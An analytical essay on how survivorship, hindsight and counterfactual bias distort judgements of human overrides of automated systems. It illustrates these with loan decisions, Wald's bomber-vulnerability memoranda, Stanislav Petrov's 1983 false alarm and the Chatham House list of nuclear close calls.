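# Survivorship and Counterfactual Bias in Judging Human Overrides of Automated Systems

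## How an override is scored and how the score can mislead

An override is a human decision to reject or replace what an automated system reports, recommends or does. For example, a pilot might disconnect the autopilot, or a loan officer might approve an applicant whom the bank's software would turn down. Some laws now require that people be able to do this. The EU AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output.

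It is hard to determine how much good the power to override automated systems does. Supporters of human control cite people who overruled a machine and seem to have averted a disaster, above all Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be false. Critics cite people who ignored a machine's good advice and made things worse. Both rely on a haphazard record, because people retell dramatic rescues and rarely write down an override that changed nothing. Any verdict on an override also depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had the human followed the machine, which no one can observe.

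### The possible cases

The machine's choice may be worse than the human's, equal to it or better. The human may override or accept. That makes six cases.

| | Machine's choice worse than the human's | The two equal | Machine's choice better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human overrides | Rescue | Override without effect | Harmful override |
| Human accepts | Missed override | Acceptance without effect | Correct acceptance |

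The names describe the result of an override, not whether the person decided well given the information at hand. "Rescue" also covers small savings, such as when an engineer cancels a needless shutdown and saves an hour of production.

Researchers who study how people use AI advice have a similar scheme. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice). Over-reliance corresponds roughly to the missed override, and under-reliance to the harmful one. Experimenters can classify these cases because they know the correct answer to each task and because, in most of the studies, participants gave their own answer before seeing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that if a person's first answer already agrees with the AI's, nobody can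 still infer whether the person relied on it. Outside the laboratory, hardly anyone records what they would have done without the machine, which probably makes missed overrides the hardest of the six cases to find. A log of overrides contains none of them, because in each one the human accepted the machine's decision.

The same override rate can produce different accuracy, depending on which recommendations the person overrides. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that is right in two cases out of three and a person who follows it in two cases out of three. If the person overrides the AI's one mistake, all three decisions are right. If they override a correct recommendation instead, they get that case wrong and leave the AI's mistake in place, so only one decision is right. *Measuring the Human Contribution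 When AI Is Allowed* (2026) concludes that tests of people who work with AI must measure both whether they catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone.

### Two losses, one of them visible

To put a number on an override, write L_i(human) for the loss that follows from the human's choice in case i, and L_i(machine) for the loss that would follow from the machine's. Loss can mean deaths, money, delay or anything else that people want less of, provided both terms use the same unit. The benefit of override i is

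b_i = L_i(machine) − L_i(human).

A positive b_i marks a rescue, a negative one a harmful override, and zero an override without effect.

The difficulty is that nobody can make both choices in the same case. Let D_i be 1 if the human overrides and 0 if the human accepts. The loss that actually occurs is then

D_i × L_i(human) + (1 − D_i) × L_i(machine).

For an override, D_i is 1, so the second term is zero and L_i(machine) never appears in the data. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes the same gap in algorithmic decision support generally, but only in settings where the decision affects the outcome. A weather forecaster who corrects the computer's forecast does not change the weather, and can work out the next day how far off each forecast was. A doctor who withholds a drug cannot observe how the same patient would have done with it.

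Even with one term missing, b_i can be bounded if losses run from 0 (nothing bad happened) to 1 (disaster). After an override that ended well, L_i(human) is 0 and b_i lies between 0 and 1, so either the override was a rescue or it changed nothing. After an override that ended in disaster, b_i lies between −1 and 0, so either the override did harm or the disaster would have happened anyway. A good outcome therefore doesn't establish a rescue unless one can also show that the machine's choice would have ended badly. Where the machine only gives a warning, showing this takes a chain of guesses about what other people would have done on hearing it.

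The formula also assumes that a machine's recommendation can affect the outcome only through the decision that the human then takes. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar notation and makes the same assumption, which seems reasonable in its setting, court hearings. The assumption is less secure for an operator who dismisses an alarm but, a little uneasy, watches the gauges more closely for the rest of the shift. If the watching prevents an accident, the alarm contributed, and it would be a mistake to credit the whole benefit to the override.

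### Outcomes that the decision hides

In some fields the missing losses follow a pattern. The selective labels problem arises when an outcome can be seen only if someone made a particular decision. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues coined the term in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases him.

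*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes a problem D'Amour encountered as a graduate student while advising a company on very small loans. Human loan officers had made the decisions, and the company had repayment data only for the loans they approved. He could therefore check the software's decision when it would have rejected a loan that an officer approved, but not when it would have approved one that an officer rejected, because that loan was never made.

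A lender can score an officer's decision to approve a loan against the software's recommendation, but not a decision to refuse one. Suppose the lender earns $100 in interest on a $1,000 loan if the borrower repays and loses the full $1,000 if the borrower defaults. Suppose also that the software recommends refusal and the officer approves. If the borrower repays, the human's loss is −100 (a gain), and b_i is 0 − (−100) = 100. If the borrower defaults, b_i is −1,000. The lender can calculate both scores because refusing would have cost it nothing. If the software instead recommends approval and the officer refuses, the human's loss is 0, and b_i is −100 if the applicant would have repaid or 1,000 if he would have defaulted. The lender can't observe which. A bank that judges its officers only on the overrides it can score therefore can't tell whether their refusals were good or bad.

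The bank cannot safely infer how refused applicants would have behaved from similar applicants whom the officers approved. The officer may have noticed something in the interview that never went into the file, so two applicants with identical files can differ in exactly the respect that led to the refusal. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) raises the same worry about judges who see more than the recorded data. Statisticians have partial remedies and have tested some of them on bail decisions. Logging every override would not solve the problem, because the bank would still not know how the refused applicants would have behaved.

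### Verdicts from people who know the ending

When the machine's loss is missing, a reviewer has to estimate it, usually knowing how the case turned out. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the person knew when making it. The two often occur together but are distinct. A reviewer can accept that an accident was unforeseeable and still rate the decision lower because it happened.

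In a hypothetical plant, 99 of every 100 evacuation alarms are false, and the supervisor cannot tell which. Evacuating causes a loss of 1 unit, and staying put during a real leak causes a loss of 50. A supervisor who always overrides the alarm saves 1 unit in each of the 99 false alarms (b_i = 1 − 0) and loses an extra 49 in the real one (b_i = 1 − 50). The net benefit over 100 alarms is 50 units, so overriding is the better policy here. After the leak, though, an inquiry may well decide that the supervisor should have known, even though the same decision on the same evidence would pass for sound judgement after a false alarm.

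Even when both losses are available, b_i is therefore a poor measure of a person on a single occasion, though it is a reasonable measure of a policy over many. When one loss has to be guessed, the bias can also affect b_i itself. A reviewer who knows that the override ended well may imagine the machine's alternative as worse than it would have been, and so overestimate the benefit. Psychologists have run experiments on how strongly a known result sways such verdicts.

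### Overrides that never enter the record

Even if every recorded override came with both losses and the reviewers were free of bias, the record could still mislead because of what is not in it. Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group by the members that passed some filter, such as being remembered or written down.

The usual illustration of survivorship bias comes from the Second World War. Casselman's *The Legend of Abraham Wald* recounts the popular version before disputing it. In that version, American bombers in 1943 were returning from combat with most of their damage on the fuselage and little around the engines, and the military wanted to put armour where the holes were. Abraham Wald, a mathematician at the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, told them to armour the engines, because the planes hit there had not come back.

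The reasoning in the Wald story is sound, but his own text is much drier. *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980) is the Center for Naval Analyses' reprint of eight wartime memoranda, which are mostly algebra, with worked examples that use hypothetical data. The fifth memorandum is the closest to the legend, but it opens with a warning the legend leaves out, that returning planes alone cannot show which parts are most vulnerable. Suppose a plane has two areas and every hole on the returning planes is in the first. The returning planes would look the same whether nothing ever hit the second area or every hit there brought the plane down. Wald therefore needed other evidence to estimate the share of hits each part would receive if no plane were ever lost. He proposed using the known spread of the enemy's guns or test firing with dummy bullets,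 but in the example he simply used each part's share of the plane's surface.

That example has 400 planes on a mission, of which 359 return: 240 with no hits, 68 with one, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. Let q be the chance that a plane survives a single hit, and assume that earlier hits do not weaken it. A plane with two hits then gets home with probability q², so 29/q² estimates how many planes took two hits, lost ones included. Wald also assumes that every lost plane had taken at least one hit. The planes that took hits must then number 400 − 240 = 160, which gives

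68/q + 29/q² + 12/q³ + 10/q⁴ = 160,

and q comes to about 0.85. To get the figure for one part, Wald multiplied q by that part's share of the holes on returning planes and divided by its share of the surface. For the engines this is 0.85 × 0.193 / 0.269, or 0.61, so a single hit on an engine brings the plane down 39% of the time.

| Part | Share of surface | Share of holes on returning planes | Chance that one hit downs the plane |
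|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 26.9% | 19.3% | 39% |
| Fuselage | 34.6% | 38.6% | 5% |
| Fuel system | 15.4% | 15.4% | 15% |
| Other parts | 23.1% | 26.7% | 2% |

Wald's memoranda contain the core of the legend, in an example with invented numbers where the fuselage has the most holes and is among the safest places to be hit. Casselman writes that Wald says nothing about what the military should do, which is very nearly right, though Wald does remark in the last memorandum that its results could serve as "guides for locating protective armor". The only witness to the military's plan to armour the wrong places is Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis, who wrote in 1980 that the military "was inclined to provide protection" for the parts with the most hits. When Casselman learned of this passage, he added a postscript calling his own indignation at the popular version overblown. Neither the memoranda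 nor Wallis's remark describes a confrontation with officers or shows that anyone moved any armour as a result. According to the publisher's note on Wald, analysts later applied his method to data from the Korean and Vietnam Wars.

The famous picture of a plane covered in red dots isn't evidence either. Liu (2025), in *That Survivorship Bias Plane*, traced it to Cameron Moll, a speaker at web conferences, who placed made-up dots on the outline of a commercial aircraft around 2005. Some of the dots even cover the area around the fuel tanks that German training posters from 1943 marked as the weak spot of American bombers.

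Wald's method carries over to overrides, but for most kinds of override nobody knows the denominator, the full number of cases against which to count the successes and failures. Wald could correct for the lost planes because he took as given how many had gone into combat, which was his denominator, as well as how many had failed to return and where hits would fall.

An example with invented numbers shows how much selective recording can matter. Of 1,000 overrides, 30 are rescues, 60 are harmful and 910 have no effect. A rescue makes a good story and has a 50% chance of being recorded. A harmful override, which the people involved may prefer to forget, has a 5% chance, and an override with no effect has a 0.1% chance.

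| | True number | Chance of entering the record | Expected number in the record | Expected number with the top two chances swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescues | 30 | 1/2 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Harmful overrides | 60 | 1/20 | 3 | 30 |
| Overrides without effect | 910 | 1/1,000 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The record contains five rescues for every harmful override, although there is actually only one rescue for every two harmful overrides. The recorded ratio is ten times too high because a rescue is ten times as likely to be recorded (a chance of 1/2 versus 1/20). In general, the recorded ratio equals the true ratio times the ratio of the recording chances. Rescues make up 3% of all overrides but about 79% of those on record. Collecting more cases in the same way does not correct this. With 100,000 overrides, the record would hold about 1,500 rescues and 300 harmful overrides, so the ratio would still be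 five to one, and the large sample would make it look more reliable.

The true ratio does not show whether these overrides did more harm than good, either, because that depends on the sizes of the b_i as well as their signs. If every rescue averted a loss of one unit and every harmful override caused a loss of one unit, the thousand overrides would leave things worse by 30 units. If the average rescue averted more than twice the loss that the average harmful override caused, they would leave things better. A single averted catastrophe could outweigh all 60 harms.

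The record can also be biased against humans. If the two recording chances are swapped, as in the last column, the same 1,000 overrides leave a record of 1.5 rescues and 30 harmful overrides. This could easily happen where an official body investigates every accident and nobody opens a file on a shift that ended normally. A reader of that record would think that people do harm twenty times for each time they help, when the true figure is two. A reader who has only one of the two records cannot tell from its contents which way it is biased.

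## Stanislav Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

The best-known override of a machine happened shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983 at Serpukhov-15, a secret station south of Moscow that received signals from satellites watching American missile fields. A computer there reported that the United States had launched nuclear missiles. The officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and he was right. Whether he prevented a nuclear war depends on what the Soviet command would have done if he had confirmed the computer's report.

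### The night at Serpukhov-15

*The Dead Hand* (Hoffman, 2011) gives the fullest account, drawing on Hoffman's interviews with Petrov. Petrov was forty-four and more of an engineer than a soldier. He normally worked on the station's software and served as commander only twice a month, to keep up with the system. He knew the system's faults well. The satellite network, called Oko ("Eye"), had gone into service in late 1982 before it was ready, and Petrov's superiors had told his team not to worry about the shortcomings.

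That night one of the satellites was nearing the top of its orbit, about 32,000 km up, and scanning the edge of the Earth for the heat of rocket engines. Day was turning to dusk over the missile fields, and the light at that hour often confused the system. The computer usually had fifteen or twenty bright objects to compare with the known flare of a rocket, but this time it had more than thirty.

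At 12:15 a.m. a siren went off and a panel lit up with the word LAUNCH. The computer rated the report's reliability as high. Petrov ordered his crew to check the equipment, which would take ten minutes, but he did not wait for them to finish. He telephoned the duty officer at headquarters and said, "I am reporting to you: this is a false alarm." Two minutes later, with the officer still on the line, the computer reported a second launch, then a third, a fourth and a fifth. The panel changed to MISSILE ATTACK, and the system automatically sent a signal to higher levels of the military. Petrov told the officer again that the alarm was false.

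Petrov had several reasons to think the alarm was false. His training had taught him that a nuclear war would begin with a massive strike, not with one missile or five. The specialists watching through the satellite's optical telescope saw nothing, and the system had gone wrong before. The ground radars had not reported anything either, but this was weak evidence because it was probably too early for them to detect a missile. According to Hoffman, Petrov did not know for sure and relied on his intuition.

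Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, proposed a likely cause. A line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and on into space would have reached the Sun at the moment of the alarm. High clouds over the base could have reflected sunlight into the infrared sensors, and the computer would have counted more launches as more clouds caught the light. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, this may have been the first time since the system became operational that the Sun, a satellite and the missile fields lined up in this way. A Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting, which is consistent with this explanation.

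Accounts differ on what Petrov did. Forden and colleagues write that he "took no action". The Arms Control Association says he defied protocol and refused to pass the alert to Moscow, while Hoffman writes that he made his report twice by telephone. If he withheld the alert, he was the only barrier between the computer and the high command, but if he reported it as false, he was giving an opinion on an alarm that other people had already received.

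Hoffman's version is probably closer to the truth. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, also concludes that the first alarm went up the chain of command automatically, apparently as far as the General Staff, the military's central command. Forden and colleagues had thought this possible because Petrov seemed to remember the General Staff calling him for more information. But nearly everything known about what happened inside the room comes from Petrov's own accounts years later. Sources also disagree about the date. Hoffman starts the shift on the evening of the 26th, which would put the alarm on the 27th, and a semi-official Russian history puts the alarm in July, probably by mistake.

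Some popular accounts make the computer's report sound more authoritative than it was. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Soviet False Alarm Incident and Able Archer 83* (2022) describes the word LAUNCH as an automatic order to prepare for retaliation, but in Hoffman's account it only announced what the computer had apparently detected. South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world* says that more than 30 computer checks confirmed the attack. Checks on data from a single satellite could all have shared the same error, and Petrov later said he doubted the report partly because it had passed them so quickly.

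### What would have had to happen next

Petrov's override prevented a war in the way usually described only if a false confirmation would have led to one. If he had confirmed the alarm, the command centres above him would have had to believe it, the leaders would have had to act on it, and missiles would have had to leave their silos before anything exposed the mistake.

Estimating the value of the override means supposing that Petrov had confirmed the alarm. Whether it mattered that Petrov, rather than another officer, was on duty is a separate question. He told the BBC in 2013 that his colleagues were all professional soldiers who would have followed instructions and reported a launch. Podvig describes an episode from the mid-1970s that suggests Soviet officers were not always so obedient. A malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Strategic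 Rocket Forces, which operated the land-based missiles. Only one put its unit on alert. The others recognised the order as an error and ignored it.

Even if Petrov's station had confirmed the alarm, the higher command centres might not have believed it. Three levels of command were above the station: the command post of the early-warning army, which also ran the radars; the main command centre of the Air Defence Forces; and the command centre of the General Staff. Podvig finds no evidence that any of them was prepared to treat the alarm as real. He earlier called it certain that they would have recognised it as false without Petrov, but now thinks this only "likely".

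The Soviet early-warning system had raised false alarms before 1983. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East, showing the system to a visiting party official, ran its combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The data simulated a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979 the system processed calibration data, the trajectory of an American missile, as if it were real. Neither alarm set off the procedure for a retaliatory launch.

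These cases support "likely" but not "certain". Seven minutes is a narrow margin. In 1983, the higher centres would also have had confirmation from the officers who knew the satellites best, and at first no radar data to contradict it. Podvig himself was more pessimistic in 2000, when he and two others wrote the article that called the incident "all but disastrous".

If the General Staff had believed the alarm, its duty officer would have set up a conference call with the political and military leaders. Podvig believes the call would have had to include at least the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Their first step would have been a "preliminary command", which makes it physically possible to transmit a launch order but does not order a launch. In peacetime the missile forces cannot carry out a launch order without it. Chatham House, the London policy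 institute, claims only that Petrov de-escalated a situation that could have led to a preliminary command.

Bruce Blair, an American nuclear analyst who had served in a US Air Force command-post unit, said on American television that Soviet leaders would have had only a couple of minutes and would have decided to retaliate. He called the incident the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war. He believed that people throughout the Soviet system, not only its leaders, expected an attack and were ready to respond very quickly.

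There is good evidence of fear in Moscow at the time. On 1 September the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. In *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a collection of interviews made for the Pentagon, Vitalii Kataev, who worked in the Communist Party's defence department, recalled that his department considered the early 1980s "a pre-wartime period" and kept someone on duty every night. Two months after the false alarm, Defence Minister Ustinov publicly admitted that the Soviets could not tell a NATO exercise from an attack, according to documents described by the History News Network.

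Frightened leaders would have been more inclined to believe a warning. But Petrov worked in the same atmosphere and still found an attack with five missiles absurd, and his superiors might have thought so too. Hoffman writes, though, that the Kremlin most feared a sudden strike that would kill the leadership before it could respond. A sick general secretary with minutes to decide might not have reasoned as calmly as Petrov, an engineer.

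### Would the Soviet Union have launched on a warning?

Whether missiles would have left their silos in time depends on Soviet launch doctrine, which specialists still dispute. A country that launches on warning fires its missiles once its sensors indicate an attack, before any enemy warhead lands. The alternative is to retaliate only after at least the first warheads have exploded.

Podvig argues that the Soviet Union had decided against launch on warning, which a high-level commission considered and rejected around the end of the 1960s. American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most Soviet missiles in their silos, so there was less need to launch quickly. The Soviet Union also had no radars close to the United States, and satellites alone could not give its leaders enough time to decide safely. In the early 1980s the military began preparing to launch while an attack was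 still under way, but Podvig says that even then it would have waited to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. He relies partly on Gennady Khromov, a Soviet official who had worked on missile programmes since the 1960s.

Blair (2014) takes the opposite view in *MAD Fiction*, arguing that both sides' command systems were too vulnerable for either to risk riding out an attack, and that the Soviets followed the Americans in adopting launch on warning. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, also report that Soviet defence leaders increasingly emphasised launch on warning, though Prime Minister Kosygin strongly opposed it.

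The most specific testimony against Podvig comes from General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces who had been responsible for their control systems. In a 1992 interview for Hines and colleagues, he said the main objective was a system that could launch as soon as it detected enemy launches. Satellites would see an attack about 30 minutes before impact, but the military considered it confirmed only once radar had established the missiles' course, about 14 minutes before impact. An order took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites, so even if the leaders took ten minutes to decide, the Soviet missiles could launch more than three minutes before impact. These timings would be irrelevant if the order always had to wait for an explosion.

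Part of the disagreement may be about what a term means. Korobushin called this posture *otvetno-vstrechnyi udar*, roughly a "retaliatory-meeting strike". Writers in English often take the term to mean launch on warning, but Khromov insisted that it meant launching after the first warheads had landed. The two sides are also partly addressing different questions, since Podvig accepts that the Soviet system was technically capable of launching on warning. Korobushin's interview is good evidence of that capability, but somewhat weaker evidence of what the leaders would have ordered. The interview survives as a summary from an interviewer's notes, and Podvig's reconstruction also relies heavily on memoirs and interviews.

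The dispute matters less for the night of 26 September than it seems. Korobushin himself said that satellite data was not enough for a launch. Radars should have detected the five missiles about 16 minutes into a real attack, and that night there were none to detect. In *Stabilizing Decisions*, Dvorkin (2015), a retired Russian major general, likewise writes that leaders decide on a launch only after receiving radar data, and that no sensible head of state would launch at once on a report of one or several missiles. Even Blair describes launch on warning as relying on satellites and ground radars. The false alarm could therefore have led to war only if leaders had broken with procedure or had misread the radars as well. Dvorkin does not rule out such an error, and warns that nobody can guarantee a reasonable response from people deciding within minutes in a crisis.

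Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB chief of foreign counter-intelligence who knew General Secretary Yuri Andropov well, saw the danger in the Soviet leadership thinking, "The Americans may attack, so we better attack first." Andropov deeply distrusted American leaders, and a false alarm might have fed his fear of an attack even after radar showed no missiles and everyone had recognised the alarm as false. However, Burr and Savranskaya report that Brezhnev had renounced pre-emption in 1980. Kalugin's scenario is possible, but nobody has produced evidence that the leadership considered a first strike that September.

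### Multiplying the chances

The chance that a confirmed alarm would have led to war is the product of the chances of each step in the chain, given that the earlier steps have happened. The figures below are invented. The low ones roughly follow Podvig's view, and the high ones Blair's.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov confirms the alarm (supposed) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Higher command centres believe it | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
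| Leaders decide to retaliate | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Missiles leave before radar or the lack of explosions exposes the error | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Chance of war | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 | about 1 in 7 |

Each entry in the low column is within a factor of 50 of its counterpart in the high column, but the results differ by a factor of 3,000. The disagreements compound because they tend to go in the same direction. Someone who thinks the Soviet command was jumpy will choose a higher number for every entry than someone who thinks it was used to faulty equipment.

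Even with the high figures, the chance that Petrov's decision prevented a war is at most 15%, so the literal claim that he saved the world is probably false. The decision was still valuable because a war would have killed so many people. According to Burr and Savranskaya, Soviet leaders heard at a 1972 exercise that an American attack would kill 80 million of their citizens. Using that figure, and ignoring deaths elsewhere, a 1-in-20,000 chance of war corresponds to 4,000 expected deaths, a 1-in-200 chance to 400,000, and a 15% chance to 12 million. A reader who cannot choose between the three columns can weight them equally, which gives a risk of about 5%, nearly all of it from the high column. For the risk to be negligible, Podvig would have to be very probably right, not just more plausible than Blair.

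Two adjustments lower the figures. The alarm had already gone up the chain, so some risk remained after Petrov called it false, and only the difference in risk can be credited to his report. If the risk was 15% with a confirmation and 1% without, he reduced it by 14 percentage points. If another officer would have rejected the alarm half the time, having Petrov on duty reduced the risk by half as much as his decision did. Kalugin's scenario would raise the figures because it includes a route to war that the table omits.

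The surviving evidence doesn't show whether Petrov's override averted a disaster or had no effect. Podvig's view of the procedure seems better supported, because even Korobushin required radar confirmation. It is much harder to know how people would have behaved in those minutes, and most of the remaining risk depends on their behavior.

### Whether he decided well

Petrov's decision was good even if it didn't affect the outcome. If a fault that would trigger such an alarm was a thousand times more likely on any given night than an American attack with five missiles, then the odds after the alarm were still a thousand to one in favour of a fault, even assuming the system never missed a real attack. The telescope showed no missiles, which raised those odds further.

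The consequences of the two possible errors also favored rejecting the alarm. If Petrov had wrongly dismissed a real attack, the radars would have shown it some 14 minutes before impact. The command would have lost warning time, but according to Podvig it could still have retaliated. Wrongly confirming the alarm might have set off events that were harder to stop. The safeguards that make it doubtful that he prevented a war also made rejecting the alarm safer.

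Petrov didn't know how the command would react, and he had to contradict a computer that its designers were proud of. Podvig told Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, that "nobody would've pressed the button", but he still credits Petrov with "courage and guts". If the missiles had been real, outcome bias would probably have counted against Petrov.

### How the story became famous

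The Soviet military had little reason to publicise the incident. A commission investigated and reported to the defence minister. Petrov said that General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the missile-defence forces, at first praised him and promised a reward. Then his superiors reprimanded him for not describing the incident in the station's war diary, though in Hoffman's account he was holding a microphone in one hand and a telephone in the other during the alarm. He never got the reward, and he believed this was because rewarding him would have meant punishing the influential people responsible for the faulty system. According to Forden and colleagues, he also believed that the investigators had wanted to make him a scapegoat. He left the military in 1984, and for ten years he did not tell his wife what had happened.

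Votintsev's memoirs probably revealed the incident in 1993, not in 1998 as popular accounts often say. Podvig cites the memoirs, including their report of the commission's findings, from a 1993 Russian military history journal. The incident received wide attention later, with a BBC interview in October 1998 and Hoffman's article in the *Washington Post* the following February.

The Association of World Citizens, an American peace group, gave Petrov an award and $1,000 in 2004. It honoured him again in 2006 at the United Nations, where Russia's mission objected that no one person could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because a launch decision required confirmation from several systems. Petrov received the Dresden Peace Prize, worth €25,000, in 2013, and a film about him, *The Man Who Saved the World*, came out in 2014. Petrov, who said he had simply been doing his job, died in 2017.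 The next year his daughter collected the $50,000 Future of Life Award on his behalf, and former UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon said that nuclear war might have occurred without Petrov's decisions.

Some online communities mark 26 September as Petrov Day, a custom that grew out of a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for his warnings about AI. The Future of Life Institute, which gave Petrov its Future of Life Award, campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons and advanced AI. The story appeals to people with these concerns because the computer could only match flashes of light against a pattern, while Petrov could ask whether anyone would start a war with five missiles. That is an advantage of having a person in charge, whether or not he prevented a war. But the case also supports building in delays and independent sensors, which would have protected the Soviet Union from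 a less thoughtful duty officer. One success cannot show how often officers in Petrov's position would judge correctly.

The other Soviet false alarms would help to answer that, but little is known about the people who handled them. Podvig writes that alarms reached the General Staff with some regularity. He is fairly confident that the most serious incidents have come to light, though he calls the record "fragmentary and incomplete". He names neither the officers who called off the Chinese "attack" of 1978 nor anyone at the command centres that ignored the mistaken alert order. They too were right to reject a machine's message. The difference is that Petrov told Western journalists his story, in which one man seemed to stand alone against a computer when the Cold War was near its worst.

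## The list of nuclear close calls

Writers on nuclear risk often list Petrov's case among other close calls. Such a list can support a broader claim than any single case, namely that human judgement has repeatedly prevented nuclear war. In the Chatham House report *Too Close for Comfort*, Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) describe 13 cases, from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 to a standoff between India and Pakistan that ended in October 2002. They conclude that individual decisions, "often in disobedience of protocol and political guidance", have "saved the day" on several occasions.

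### How the cases got onto the list

Lewis and colleagues looked for cases in which someone contemplated using nuclear weapons and nearly did so because of misjudgement or misperception. They left out weapons accidents and losses of nuclear material. They also left out the Berlin crisis of 1961, because they focused on how "prudent judgment" prevents nuclear use, and the escalation in Berlin seems to have come from deliberate hedging by both sides.

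The study therefore chose its cases partly because prudent judgement might have mattered in them, and then found that it did matter. This is a reasonable way to learn how judgement works in a crisis, but it cannot show how often judgement prevents a war or how judgement compares with other safeguards, such as a second radar or a rule that several people must agree.

The evidence comes from declassified documents, testimony and interviews. Lewis and colleagues tried to find more than one source for each case but could not always do so, because governments keep such events secret and the people responsible for errors rarely want to discuss them. The United States and Britain release more about near misses than other nuclear states do, but Lewis and colleagues stress that this does not mean the two countries are more prone to such incidents. China and North Korea have no cases on the list, which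 may only mean that nothing has leaked. Lewis and colleagues warn that the 13 cases could be nearly all there are, or "only the visible part of a much larger iceberg".

### What people did in the 13 cases

Lewis and colleagues label each case by its cause, such as "technical error" or "conflict escalation". Sorting the cases by what people did is more useful for judging human overrides, though some could arguably go in another row.

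| What people did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Rejected a machine's report on their own judgement | Soviet satellite alarm, 1983 |
| Restrained, refused or disregarded another person | Soviet submarine B-59, 1962; American U-2 astray over Soviet territory, 1962; Penkovsky warning, 1962; Israel, 1973 |
| Followed procedure | British nuclear forces, 1962; American false alarms, 1979 and 1980; Norwegian rocket, 1995 |
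| Eased a conflict through leaders or mediators, or took no single decisive step | NATO exercise Able Archer, 1983; Soviet coup, 1991; India and Pakistan, 1999 and 2001–02 |

Petrov's is the only case in which a person overruled a machine mainly on his own judgement. The American false alarms are also overrides in the broad sense that officers rejected a computer's warning, but they could check other sensors. In November 1979 a missile-warning system received test data that simulated a Soviet attack, and the North American air defence command, NORAD, checked its radars and found nothing. In June 1980 a faulty chip caused another false alarm. A general telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, to say that 220 Soviet missiles were on their way, then rang again to correct the number to 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski was due to inform President Carter, he learned in a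 third call that no other warning system had detected anything.

In January 1995, Russian radar correctly detected a Norwegian research rocket, but the rocket looked much like a Trident missile launched from a submarine. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice apparently never reached the radar crews. President Yeltsin, with his nuclear briefcase open, discussed the rocket's track by telephone with the chief of the General Staff until they could see that it would land outside Russia.

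The Penkovsky case is unusual because it partly reveals the counterfactual. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet intelligence officer who spied for Britain and the United States, was to warn of an imminent Soviet attack by making two telephone calls a minute apart, with three short breaths in each. The signal came in November 1962, after his arrest. Gervase Cowell, who ran the British intelligence station in Moscow, guessed that the Soviets had made Penkovsky reveal the code, and did not tell London. Lewis and colleagues count this among the cases where individual judgement helped. But Penkovsky's CIA handler received the same signal and reported it, and his superiors made further checks, which ended with the Soviet Union expelling an American diplomat. London might have reacted less calmly than Washington, but Cowell's silence probably did not affect whether there was a war.

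The evidence for frequent disobedience is also thin. Cowell ignored his instructions, and Petrov may have done so too. In 1973 Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, reportedly refused her defence minister's request to prepare a nuclear demonstration, but she had the authority to refuse. According to Lewis and colleagues, three senior officers on B-59 had to agree before the submarine could fire its nuclear weapon. If so, an officer who withheld his consent was using the rule as intended.

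### What the list leaves out

Routine alarms are mostly missing from the list. Lewis and colleagues cite suggestions that false alarms were frequent in the Soviet Union, but the only Soviet one they list is Petrov's. They omit the alarms of 1978 and 1979, which Soviet command centres also dismissed. Including such cases would raise the count of machine warnings that people correctly rejected. It would also make each rejection look more ordinary, since the organisation was well practised at handling alarms.

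The list also omits people who used their own judgement and made things more dangerous, though the same crises include several. Saturday 27 October 1962 is known as "Black Saturday" mainly because a Soviet missile brought down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. According to *Seconds from Midnight*, The American Scholar's review of Serhii Plokhy's history of the missile crisis, the panicking commander of a Soviet battery had disobeyed his superior's orders. Lewis and colleagues mention this briefly, but their case study is a different U-2 pilot, who strayed into Soviet airspace that day and reduced the danger by ignoring a strange voice on the radio that was directing him deeper in and finding his way out.

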